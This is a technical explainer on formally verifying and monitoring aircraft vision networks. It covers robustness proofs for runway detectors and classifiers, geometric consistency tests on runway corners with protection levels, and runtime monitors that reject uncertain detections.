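Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set, including untested ones. If each pixel in a 32 × 32 greyscale image may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, the image has 3¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, a number with 489 digits. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can still cover all of them because it analyses the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on each image.

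### Local robustness

The usual property is local robustness. Engineers choose a reference image x₀ that the network handles correctly and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier f is robust around x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

For a detector, the condition can concern the box instead:

IoU(predicted box for x, true box) ≥ t for every such x

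Here t is the minimum overlap. The true box stays where it is, because changing the pixels slightly does not move the runway.

Engineers mostly study three kinds of change. Noise alters each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness change shifts all pixels by the same amount, up to β. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey value by the same factor, between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Noise of up to 0.05 includes every brightness shift of up to 0.05, so noise is the harder test when the limits are equal.

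The verifier can return a proof, find a counterexample (an altered image that breaks the property), or run out of time.

### Exact solvers

The ReLU function makes the problem hard. If the sign of every ReLU's input were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and a computer could quickly find its worst case. But 50 ReLUs whose inputs could each be positive or negative give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Exact solvers try to rule out most of these without examining each one.

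A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample. It checks whether the network's equations, the permitted pixel values and the opposite of the desired property can all hold at once. The opposite might be that "vehicle" scores at least as high as "aircraft". If the solver cannot determine this directly, it picks a ReLU and considers positive and negative inputs to it separately. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the network is robust around that image.

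Mixed-integer programming turns the same choice into a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × d, y ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

These conditions force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. An optimiser then searches for the permitted image that brings the network closest to breaking the property. Both methods always find the answer if they have enough time, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs.

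### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster. It calculates a range for each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate ranges for the second, and continues to the output. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), with a in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The lowest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. An exact solver would not need to split this ReLU.

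The ranges become too wide in later layers because interval arithmetic does not account for the inputs that neurons share. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2a + b), which lies in [0.9, 1.5], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second. The true result is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic pairs the lowest value of each neuron with the highest of the other, although these cannot occur together, and gives [−0.2, 1.0]. This range is three times as wide as the true one and includes impossible negative values. If every layer tripled the width, the range after ten layers would be about 59,000 times as wide as the true one.

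Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier values, so the 2a terms cancel in this example. They lose precision only at undecided ReLUs, which they enclose between straight lines. For instance, if z lies in [−1, 1], the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0 where the ReLU gives 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a paper on data transmission, ranks interval arithmetic as the fastest and loosest of these methods. It ranks α-CROWN, which adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten the bounds, as the slowest and tightest.

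Loose bounds can prevent a tool from proving that a robust network is robust, but they never lead it to certify a fragile one. The leading tools therefore combine both approaches by propagating bounds, splitting an undecided ReLU if the bounds are too loose, and propagating again. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

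### A runway object classifier at Airbus

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues verified a prototype classifier that Airbus had trained on video from real flights. Unlike a detector, it receives a 32 × 32 grey image centred on one object and chooses between aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). The researchers tested robustness only around those 1,145 images, using the solver Marabou.

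Brightness was encoded as one extra input that feeds every pixel equally, so only one number varies, whereas with noise all 1,024 pixels vary separately. Changing the contrast multiplies the pixel values by a factor, and Marabou cannot handle the multiplication if both the factor and the pixel values vary. A separate network was therefore built for each image, with the pixel values fixed.

For each image they wanted answers for five noise limits combined with six brightness limits, or 30 queries. They reduced the number by using monotonicity: a counterexample at a small limit is also a counterexample at every larger one, and a proof at a large limit also covers every smaller one. In a grid of brightness against noise, a staircase-shaped line therefore separates the proofs from the counterexamples, and the algorithm follows that line:

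1. Start with the largest noise limit and the smallest brightness limit.
2. If the solver finds a counterexample, mark every larger brightness limit at that noise level as failed, and move to the next lower noise limit.
3. If it finds a proof, mark every smaller noise limit at that brightness level as proved, and move to the next higher brightness limit.
4. Continue to the edge of the grid, and settle the last row or column by repeatedly halving the range.

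This saved 59% of the noise and brightness queries. For contrast, where only one limit varies, halving the range saved 62%.

Each query could take up to 6.25 hours and each image up to 80 hours. The noise and brightness analysis finished for 1,097 of the 1,145 images, or 96%. The table gives some of the results.

| Permitted change | Images | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 98% |
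| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 87% |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,145 | 96% |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 1,145 | 73% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 21% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1% |

The 96% overstates how often the solver reached an answer. For noise of 0.05 without a brightness change, the detailed counts are 235 proofs and 325 counterexamples, which apparently leaves 537 images, almost half, with no answer.

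The network tolerates brightness and contrast changes better than noise, which Elboher and colleagues find reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. This is only partly reassuring, because their brightness change is simpler than real light. It adds the same number to every pixel without capping the total, whereas a real camera saturates at white. Low sun also casts shadows, which no uniform shift can reproduce.

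### From box edges to IoU

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) extended bound propagation to bounding boxes. A standard verifier first computes a range for each of the box's four edges. The method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges can have, which is awkward because IoU is not a linear function of the edges.

Suppose the true box is 20 pixels wide and 10 high. The verifier shows that the predicted left and right edges are each within 3 pixels of the true ones, and the top and bottom are exact. The simple method applies interval arithmetic to each part of the formula:

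- The predicted width is between 14 and 26 pixels, so the area is between 140 and 260.
- The overlap is between 14 and 20 pixels wide, so its area is between 140 and 200.
- The total area covered is 200 + [140, 260] − [140, 200], or between 140 and 320.
- The IoU is therefore between 140/320 = 0.44 and 200/140 = 1.43.

An IoU above 1 is impossible, and the lower limit of 0.44 is too low to prove that the box keeps an IoU of 0.5. As in the subtraction example, the error arises because the method combines the largest predicted box with the smallest overlap, although no single box has both.

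Cohen and colleagues noticed that moving any edge towards its true position raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. In the example, the narrowest box has the lowest IoU, 140/200 = 0.70, so the proof succeeds.

They tested both versions on a small runway network and 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 under noise when CROWN is used to bound the box edges.

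| Noise limit | Simple interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| 0.0006 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |

When they used interval arithmetic inside the network as well, they could not prove a single box stable.

The better IoU calculation clearly helps, but the noise is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004, so even the largest limit in the table is a fifth of a step. For brightness shifts of 0.008, about two steps, the exact calculation proved 67% of the boxes stable. Results were worst for distant runways. In one landing approach, a brightness shift of 0.002 left a worst-case IoU of 0.34.

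The network is also much simpler than a YOLO detector. It returns the four edges of one box, without a confidence score or duplicate boxes. In a full detector, a small change could make a different candidate score highest, so the verifier would have to bound thousands of scores and track them through non-maximum suppression. Cohen and colleagues leave YOLO and non-maximum suppression to future work.

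### Key points for landing

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) examines a Boeing network for the stage after detection. The network locates 16 points on the runway, including its corners and the corners of its markings. For each point, it scores every pixel of a 112 × 112 image and picks the highest-scoring pixel as the location. It has 75 layers and about 2 million weights. Some of the same researchers had already applied their verifier, Venus, to a Boeing object detection system and a landing controller (Kouvaros et al., 2021).

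Venus first runs interval arithmetic to find the ReLUs that are already decided, then applies slower, tighter methods to the rest. It splits undecided ReLUs up to a set limit and passes what remains to a mixed-integer solver. The property requires all 16 points to stay on the same pixel. That is strict, but the original photographs are 4,000 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift in the small image is about 36 pixels in the original.

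The researchers chose 20 images and allowed three hours for each query:

| Permitted change | Robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The proofs for noise cover changes far too small for any camera to record. At a noise level of 0.001, which is only a quarter of an 8-bit step, no image passed. The network did better when only the pixels near each key point could change. With noise of 0.01, it was robust on every image when the neighbourhoods were of size 2 and on none when they were of size 64.

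Cohen and colleagues compared these results with their own to estimate how much noise a complete landing system could tolerate. Their runway detector was stable on every image up to noise of 0.0002, and Boeing's key point network up to 0.00000001. A system that used both would be proved stable on every image only up to the smaller figure, since its guarantee can be no stronger than that of its weakest network. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and images.

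### A taxiing aircraft in closed loop

Robustness to noise is little evidence that an aircraft will stay on the runway. To show that it will, engineers would like to prove that the controller steers correctly on every image the camera could produce, but nobody can write down that set of images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this would mean defining, in pixels, everything that looks like a runway.

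Their solution was to replace the camera with a second network, a generator, that draws the view from a given position. They worked with a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The controller estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, then sets the steering angle to

φ = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ

An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead would therefore steer about 3.7° back towards the centre. The verification goes through these steps:

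1. Train the generator on 10,000 simulator images. Its inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers for variations such as where the dashes of the centre line appear.
2. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has 4 inputs, where the controller alone had 128 pixels.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
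4. For each cell, use bound propagation and splitting to find the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated image can cause.
5. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step, and repeat.

The result describes the aircraft's behaviour rather than a picture. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some cells near the runway's edge where the aircraft points outwards, the analysis couldn't rule out that it would leave the runway.

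The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Its training images show a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, so the proof doesn't extend to rain, dusk or another airport. Katz and colleagues also restricted the two extra inputs after finding that extreme values produced unrealistic images. To check coverage, they calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This check showed that an alternative generator missed large parts of the centre line markings, but it cannot reveal conditions missing from the training images.

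The size of the images and networks was also a problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a follow-up that uses another method, lists the simplifications that made the original analysis feasible. The original researchers replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it, and reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, a resolution at which a distant aircraft would disappear.

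### The largest detectors verified so far

The 2026 competition had one object detector among its benchmarks, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and returns five candidate boxes for each of 13 × 13 cells, or 845 boxes. The benchmark, which also appeared in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), requires that at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above a threshold after any permitted change to the image. The network could meet this requirement while returning dozens of false alarms, because the other boxes are not restricted.

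According to *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors that resist deliberate attacks, Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a runway detector with larger inputs, a modified YOLOv2 that takes 128 × 128 crops of LARD images. They used interval arithmetic, which had proved nothing about Cohen and colleagues' network. It probably worked here because they also used it in training, which rewards narrow ranges. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

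Bougacha and colleagues chose images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels for LARD 2.0 so that runways would remain recognisable at 6,000 metres. These images have 64 times as many pixels as the certified crops. Cropping an image around the runway also requires finding the runway first, which is the detector's job.

The difficulty of verification depends on how many pixels may change as well as on the number of weights. The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its queries change only a single pixel. Such a query probably leaves most ReLUs decided, while noise on every pixel of a large image leaves far more of them undecided.

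### Using a proof as evidence

As MLEAP pointed out, such proofs are local. As an aircraft approaches, the runway's edge moves across the image, and the value of a pixel that goes from grass to asphalt might change by 0.3. That is hundreds of times the noise limit in Cohen and colleagues' proofs, so a proof for one video frame generally does not cover the next.

The reference images are therefore a sample, and the share of them with proofs is only an estimate of the share among similar images. Even if a verifier proved robustness around all of 1,000 independent images, the upper bound from the 3/n rule on the share of similar images without that robustness would be 0.3%. Each proof removes the uncertainty about small changes to one image, but the developers still have to show that the images represent the ODD.

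For networks with a few physical inputs, engineers can state a property over whole ranges of those inputs, without reference images. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, contains 45 networks that advise aircraft to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. This approach suits the software that decides how to avoid traffic much better than the detector that finds it.

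A manufacturer would also have to trust the verifier and apply it to the right network. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds, so a result very close to the limit may not hold there. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after the proof produces a different network, which needs a new proof. Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and some of its benchmarks exist only to catch faulty verifiers. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that writes out its proofs, which a separate, simpler program could then check.

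Counterexamples require less trust than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see whether it fails. Kouvaros and colleagues found many altered images that caused failures but looked the same as the originals to a person, and concluded that the Boeing network would probably introduce position errors in use. For networks of realistic size, these tools are currently more practical for finding such failures before flight than for proving that none exist.

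## Can the known shape of a runway expose a wrong position estimate?

A runway's known shape can often expose a wrong position estimate, because the shape doesn't change and surveyors have measured where the corners are. If a network puts one corner in the wrong place in an image, the four corners may no longer match a view of that runway from any position. Software can check for this on every image in flight without needing the aircraft's true position. Engineers took the idea from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect faulty satellites.

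*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by researchers at Stanford University and Airbus's A³ unit, applies the test to a landing camera. The system handles each image in five steps:

1. A detector finds the runway, and the software cuts out a square of 224 × 224 pixels around it.
2. A network locates the four corners and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
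3. A solver finds the pose (the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw) that best explains those corners.
4. The software calculates where the corners would appear from that pose.
5. It compares these points with the network's corners and rejects the whole set if they differ too much.

The researchers simulated the detector in step 1 by drawing random squares until one contained the whole runway, so their results leave out any image in which a real detector would have missed the runway.

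### Corners with a stated uncertainty

For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of values, with 7 × 7 cells if the network is a standard ResNet18. Picking the cell with the highest value would place the corner only to within a 32-pixel square. The soft argmax operation gives a finer position by applying a softmax to the 49 values and using the results as weights to average the cell positions. If columns 3 and 4 (counting from 0) have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 3.7 out of 6, or about pixel 138 of 224. But if two places look equally like the corner, the average falls between them.

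A separate layer outputs the eight standard deviations. Nobody can label these in advance, so the network learns them through its loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one coordinate, leaving out a constant, this is

loss = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

where σ is the predicted standard deviation. For a corner that is 2 pixels off, a σ of 1 costs 2.0, a σ of 2 costs 1.2 and a σ of 4 costs 1.5. The cheapest choice is the typical size of the error on similar images.

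These standard deviations are calibrated if the true positions fall inside the predicted ranges at the right rates, for example within one σ 68% of the time and within two σ 95% of the time. In general,

P(true coordinate ≤ predicted ρ-quantile) = ρ

for every ρ between 0 and 1. Sharpness here is simply the size of σ.

### Solving for the pose

The solver searches for the pose that minimises the sum of

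((measured coordinate − projected coordinate) / σ)²

over the eight coordinates. Engineers call this the perspective-n-point problem. It becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude, where the runway looks very flat.

A navigation filter needs to know how uncertain the pose estimate is. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of calculating this uncertainty. The fastest assumes that small changes of pose move the corners proportionally. It can give sharp, well-calibrated results, but it was overconfident in some scenarios. Feeding successive poses into a Kalman filter made the estimates 50% sharper, and they stayed calibrated on average.

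### The consistency test

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) relies on spare measurements. A satellite receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so six satellites leave two measurements to spare. If one satellite's clock jumps, no position fits all six measured distances.

Four corners provide eight measurements, and the aircraft's pose has six unknowns, which leaves two constraints for checking the estimate. With a calibrated camera, these constraints test whether the shape is a rectangle and whether its length-to-width ratio is right. The solver can fit any other error in the corners by changing the estimated pose.

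The test adds up the squared differences from step 5, each divided by its σ. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviations correct, the sum S follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

Setting this to 0.001 gives s = 2 × ln 1,000, or about 13.8. A system that rejects anything above 13.8 keeps 99.9% of the good images. At 30 images a second, it would still reject a good one about every 33 seconds. Raising the limit to 23.0 reduces false rejections to about one an hour but lets more faults through.

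If another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw), the solver has only three unknowns, which leaves more spare measurements.

| Corners used | Spare measurements, full pose | 99.9% limit | Spare measurements, attitude supplied | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cannot solve | – | 1 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.8 | 5 | 20.5 |

When the system estimates a full pose from four corners, it can reject an image but can't identify which corner is wrong. Removing any one corner leaves three, which are just enough to estimate the pose, with no extra measurements to check whether those three are consistent.

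### The printed rule is backwards

The pseudocode in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance* calculates p as the chi-square probability density at S and rejects the image if p is above a threshold. A standard test instead calculates the tail probability, which is the chance of a sum at least as large as S, and rejects the image if that probability is below the threshold. This table applies both rules with a threshold of 0.001.

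| S | Density | Printed rule | Tail probability | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Reject | 0.61 | Accept |
| 30 | 0.00000015 | Accept | 0.0000003 | Reject |

The printed rule, taken literally, would discard good corners and accept very bad ones. It is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's text says that a sum above the limit should trigger the alert. Reversing the inequality would fix the rule for two degrees of freedom. With more corners, the density is also low for unusually good fits, so developers should use the tail probability instead. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, states the test correctly.

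### Results on LARD

The researchers trained on 10,093 images from LARD, the runway dataset described earlier, and validated on 1,261. They compared soft argmax with a conventional final layer that computes the coordinates directly.

| Network | Mean error, conventional layer | Mean error, soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
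| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

Soft argmax is clearly better, but the test was easy. LARD's training images are synthetic, and the researchers split them at random rather than by runway, so the same runway could appear in both training and testing. An error of half a pixel under these conditions is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be on a new runway in real flight.

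The ResNet18 network had a typical σ of about 1 pixel and was close to calibrated, though slightly overconfident. The researchers suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. (Their printed loss omits a factor of ½ before the logarithm. Training on it literally would make each σ about 29% too small, so this may be part of the cause, or simply another misprint.)

An error of this size affects the test. If the true σ is 1.2 times the predicted one, S comes out 1.44 times too large, and the share of good images with S above 13.8 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Predicted standard deviations that are too large make S too small and let faults pass. The paper nevertheless recommends slight underconfidence to keep the test sensitive, which contradicts its explanation two sentences earlier.

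For the fault test, the researchers imitated a mistake the network had made, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They shifted the reference points by that distance for every validation image and recalculated S. The values of S for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal cases, which closely followed the chi-square distribution. This shows that the method works on one kind of large error, but the paper gives no detection rate for smaller or different errors.

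### Errors that fit another pose

The test cannot detect corner errors that match the view from some other pose. The paper acknowledges this for the extreme case in which all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated. If maintenance leaves the camera turned by a tenth of a degree, all four corners shift sideways together, the solver fits the shift by changing its yaw estimate, and S stays small. If inertial sensors supply the yaw, much of the shift shows up in S, because a sideways movement of the aircraft would displace the near corners more than the far ones.

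Confusing one runway with another is more dangerous. Many airports have parallel runways of equal length and width. If the detector picks the runway on the left and the software uses the coordinates of the one on the right, the corners fit perfectly, but the estimated position is off by the distance between the runways, perhaps several hundred metres.

The other runway doesn't have to be the same size, because a single camera can't distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one farther away. Suppose the software is set up for a runway of 2,250 × 45 metres, but the runway in view measures 3,000 × 60 metres. Both are 50 times as long as they are wide. If the aircraft is 4,000 metres away and 210 metres up, the software would estimate that it is 3,000 metres away and about 158 metres up. The estimated approach path would still be a normal 3°, so there would be no alert. The error can't be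 detected from the runway corners alone, but a satellite position or a radio altimeter would reveal it.

### How wrong can an accepted position be?

Satellite navigation answers this with a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has slipped through the test. If the protection level exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew uses other instruments. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues derived one for runway corners:

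protection level = g × λ + k × σₚ

Here λ is the size of the largest fault that could plausibly go undetected, in units of the test's residual. The slope g converts λ into metres for the most damaging fault. The last term covers ordinary noise, where σₚ is the standard deviation of the position and k is a multiplier set by the permitted risk.

They allowed a total risk of 1 in 100,000, half of it for faults, and assumed that each corner is badly wrong in 1 image out of 10,000. A runway has four corners, so about 1 image in 2,500 has a bad corner, and the test may miss at most 1 in 80 of these faults.

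No data supports that assumed fault rate. The paper says neural networks have no equivalent of the long failure records that satellite operators keep. When the method estimates a full pose from four corners, it covers only single-corner faults. If the real rate were 1 in 100, two corners would fail together in about 6 images out of 10,000, even if they failed independently. This is 60 times the whole risk allowance, so no protection level could meet the target. Independence is also doubtful, since misplacing the far end of a runway moves two corners at once.

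In simulations of a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with corner errors of 1 pixel, the protection level at 2 kilometres was over 700 metres along the approach. The sideways and vertical levels were 24 to 52 metres, which is large for an aircraft that is only a little over 100 metres up at that distance on a 3° descent. With the attitude supplied, the levels at 2 kilometres fell to less than 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically.

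More reference points also help. At 1 kilometre, going from 4 points to 20 reduced the level along the approach from over 400 metres to roughly 32. But the extra points lie along the runway's edges, and the calculation treats their errors as independent. If the network followed the edge of a paved shoulder instead, the errors of all the points on that side would be correlated.

With the same simulated camera, a fault can easily go undetected. From 1,000 metres before the runway and 150 metres up, the far end is 92 pixels wide. A line 184 metres short of it would be 96 pixels wide and about 13 pixels lower in the image. A slightly different height and pitch would explain the 13 pixels, so only the 4 extra pixels of width are evidence of a fault. S would average about 12, so with a limit of 13.8 the fault would be missed more than half the time. The height estimate would be about 2.5 metres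 too low. Developers therefore can't assume that the clear separation on LARD holds for other cameras and distances.

To measure real fault rates, developers need data from many landing approaches with exact reference positions. *PASS* (2026) is a simulator for developing integrity checks for Category III landings, which are those in the lowest visibility. It provides the aircraft's true position and orientation along with the runway corner coordinates, so developers can calculate each corner's error directly. They still have to supply the detector and the test, and show that simulated faults are as frequent as real ones.

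### Adding uncertainty to YOLO-Pose

YOLO-Pose networks find objects and their key points in one pass. Klushyn and colleagues add extra layers to a finished network. These layers predict a horizontal spread, a vertical spread and the correlation between them, which describe a tilted ellipse around each corner. In training, they give small objects extra weight because the ellipses for those objects are otherwise less well calibrated. They then rescale the ellipses on held-out images.

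A difficulty for any chi-square test is that these networks make more large errors than a Gaussian predicts. Their usual loss for a point at distance r from its true position is

1 − e^(−r² / (2s²κ²))

where s² is the object's area and κ is a constant for the type of point. Once r is large, the loss is almost flat, so training has little incentive to correct gross errors. A Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, fits better. If the errors followed one with five degrees of freedom, about 1.3% of good images would exceed a limit meant for 0.1%, even with the correct standard deviations.

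Klushyn and colleagues compared several versions on COCO's photographs of people, where the key points are joints and facial features. The table gives results for the smallest YOLO26-Pose network, which has a built-in estimate of uncertainty. Coverage error is the average gap between the stated share of points inside the ellipses and the observed share. Spread error is the average relative gap between predicted and actual error sizes.

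| Source of uncertainty | Coverage error | Spread error |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 4.2 points | 39% |
| Built-in, rescaled | 1.4 points | 35% |
| Added layers, Gaussian | 5.5 points | 4% |
| Added layers, Student-t | 0.6 points | 3% |

For landing, they used the Gaussian version because the navigation filter requires it. Their dataset is far better than LARD for this purpose. It has over a million real images from several airports, taken by day, at dusk, at dawn and at night, from about 6,000 metres away until touchdown, with satellite reference positions. The Gaussian ellipses fitted runway corners much better than they fitted human joints, probably because runways vary less and other objects seldom hide them. But the dataset is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

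Converting the ellipses into uncertainty about the aircraft's position made the calibration worse. The paper gives two reasons. The proportional approximation breaks down at long range, where the runway covers few pixels, and the calculation treats the camera's settings and mounting as exact.

In fog at Charlotte, the network failed in several frames and the ellipses did not consistently grow. Klushyn and colleagues therefore recommend additional safeguards such as integrity checks. The geometric test could catch some of these failures, unless the corners predicted in fog happen to form a plausible runway.

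They also discard corners with large ellipses before solving for the position. This removes bad measurements but also reduces the redundancy that the test depends on. With only three of the four corners, solving for the full pose leaves no spare measurements to check. If their system takes its attitude from the inertial sensors, as it can, three corners leave three spare measurements.

### Why traffic has no such check

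The method requires known reference points, which another aircraft does not have. A bounding box gives four measurements, but the unknowns include the aircraft's position in three dimensions, its wingspan, its height and the direction it faces. Even before allowing for error, there are more unknowns than measurements, so any box of reasonable proportions fits some aircraft at some distance. For example, with the 1,024-pixel camera described earlier, a light aeroplane with an 11-metre wingspan at 980 metres and an airliner with a 35-metre wingspan at 3,100 metres both appear 10 pixels wide.

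Movement provides a weaker check on whether a detected object is an aircraft. An aircraft follows a smooth path, and its image grows as it approaches. But an aircraft on a collision course barely moves across the image until it is close, so it can be hard to distinguish from a speck on the windscreen, which also stays in place between frames.

Missed detections are the bigger obstacle. During an approach, the software's database indicates that a runway should be in view, so failing to detect one is a warning. The software has no comparable data about a glider without a transponder, so a missed glider can go unnoticed.

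## Can monitors and redundant networks catch errors in flight?

Monitors and redundant networks can catch some errors, but only by also discarding correct results. A runtime monitor is a separate function that accepts or rejects the network's input or output during flight. In a runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together rejected 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong and 39% of those on which it was right. Another approach, long established in avionics, is to run two different networks and compare their results. This helps only to the extent that the two networks fail on different images.

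Rejecting an output turns misleading information into missing information. This is often worthwhile on an approach, since the FAA rates missing guidance as less serious than misleading guidance. Rejecting outputs helps much less with traffic, because a detector that misses an aircraft returns no box for a monitor to reject.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check, and put one of each kind around a runway detector.

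An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain, usually with data from other sensors. In the experiment, it compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing approach cone. Satellite and inertial sensors could supply both measurements. Such rules are explicit, so developers can verify and certify the monitor much like other software. This monitor did not check the weather, because the LARD images come with no weather data.

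An out-of-distribution monitor (the "image monitor" below) checks whether an image resembles the training images. It measures four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outer 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls outside its limits. It uses no information about the detector, so it can reject an image that the detector would have handled well.

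An out-of-model-scope monitor (the "network monitor" below) looks for signs of failure in the numbers that the detector produces. To build one, Dario and colleagues collected the last layer's values for every correct detection in the training images, sorted them into groups, and recorded the range of each value within each group. In flight, their monitor rejects a detection whose values don't fit the ranges of any group. Other monitors of this kind use the confidence score, disagreement within an ensemble, or implausible changes between frames.

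The ODD and image monitors don't need the detector's output, so they run before it. The network monitor runs last.

### Results on ordinary images

The detector was a YOLOv5-n, the smallest YOLOv5 network. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The limits were those given earlier, an IoU of 0.7 and a confidence score of 0.695, and any miss or false alarm again made the whole image wrong. Three measures describe each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set:

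- Safety gain is the share of images that are wrong and rejected.
- Residual hazard is the share of images that are wrong and accepted.
- Availability cost is the share of images that are right and rejected.

The last column of the table follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
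| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and network | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and network | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together halved the residual hazard, but mostly because they rejected 41% of the images. The share of images the network got wrong fell only from 20.2% in the full set to 17.7% among those kept. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, close to the measured 9.7%. The network monitor was the most selective. On its own it rejected 11% of the images, and the network had got 38% of those wrong.

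Dario and colleagues note that the gain from combining monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, since the same would be true of monitors that rejected images at random.

The ODD monitor's main purpose is to stop the aircraft from relying on the detector in conditions for which the developers have no test evidence. It scores very poorly on these measures, because the detector was wrong on only 22% of the images the monitor rejected. But rejecting a correct detection outside the approach cone arguably shouldn't count against the monitor at all.

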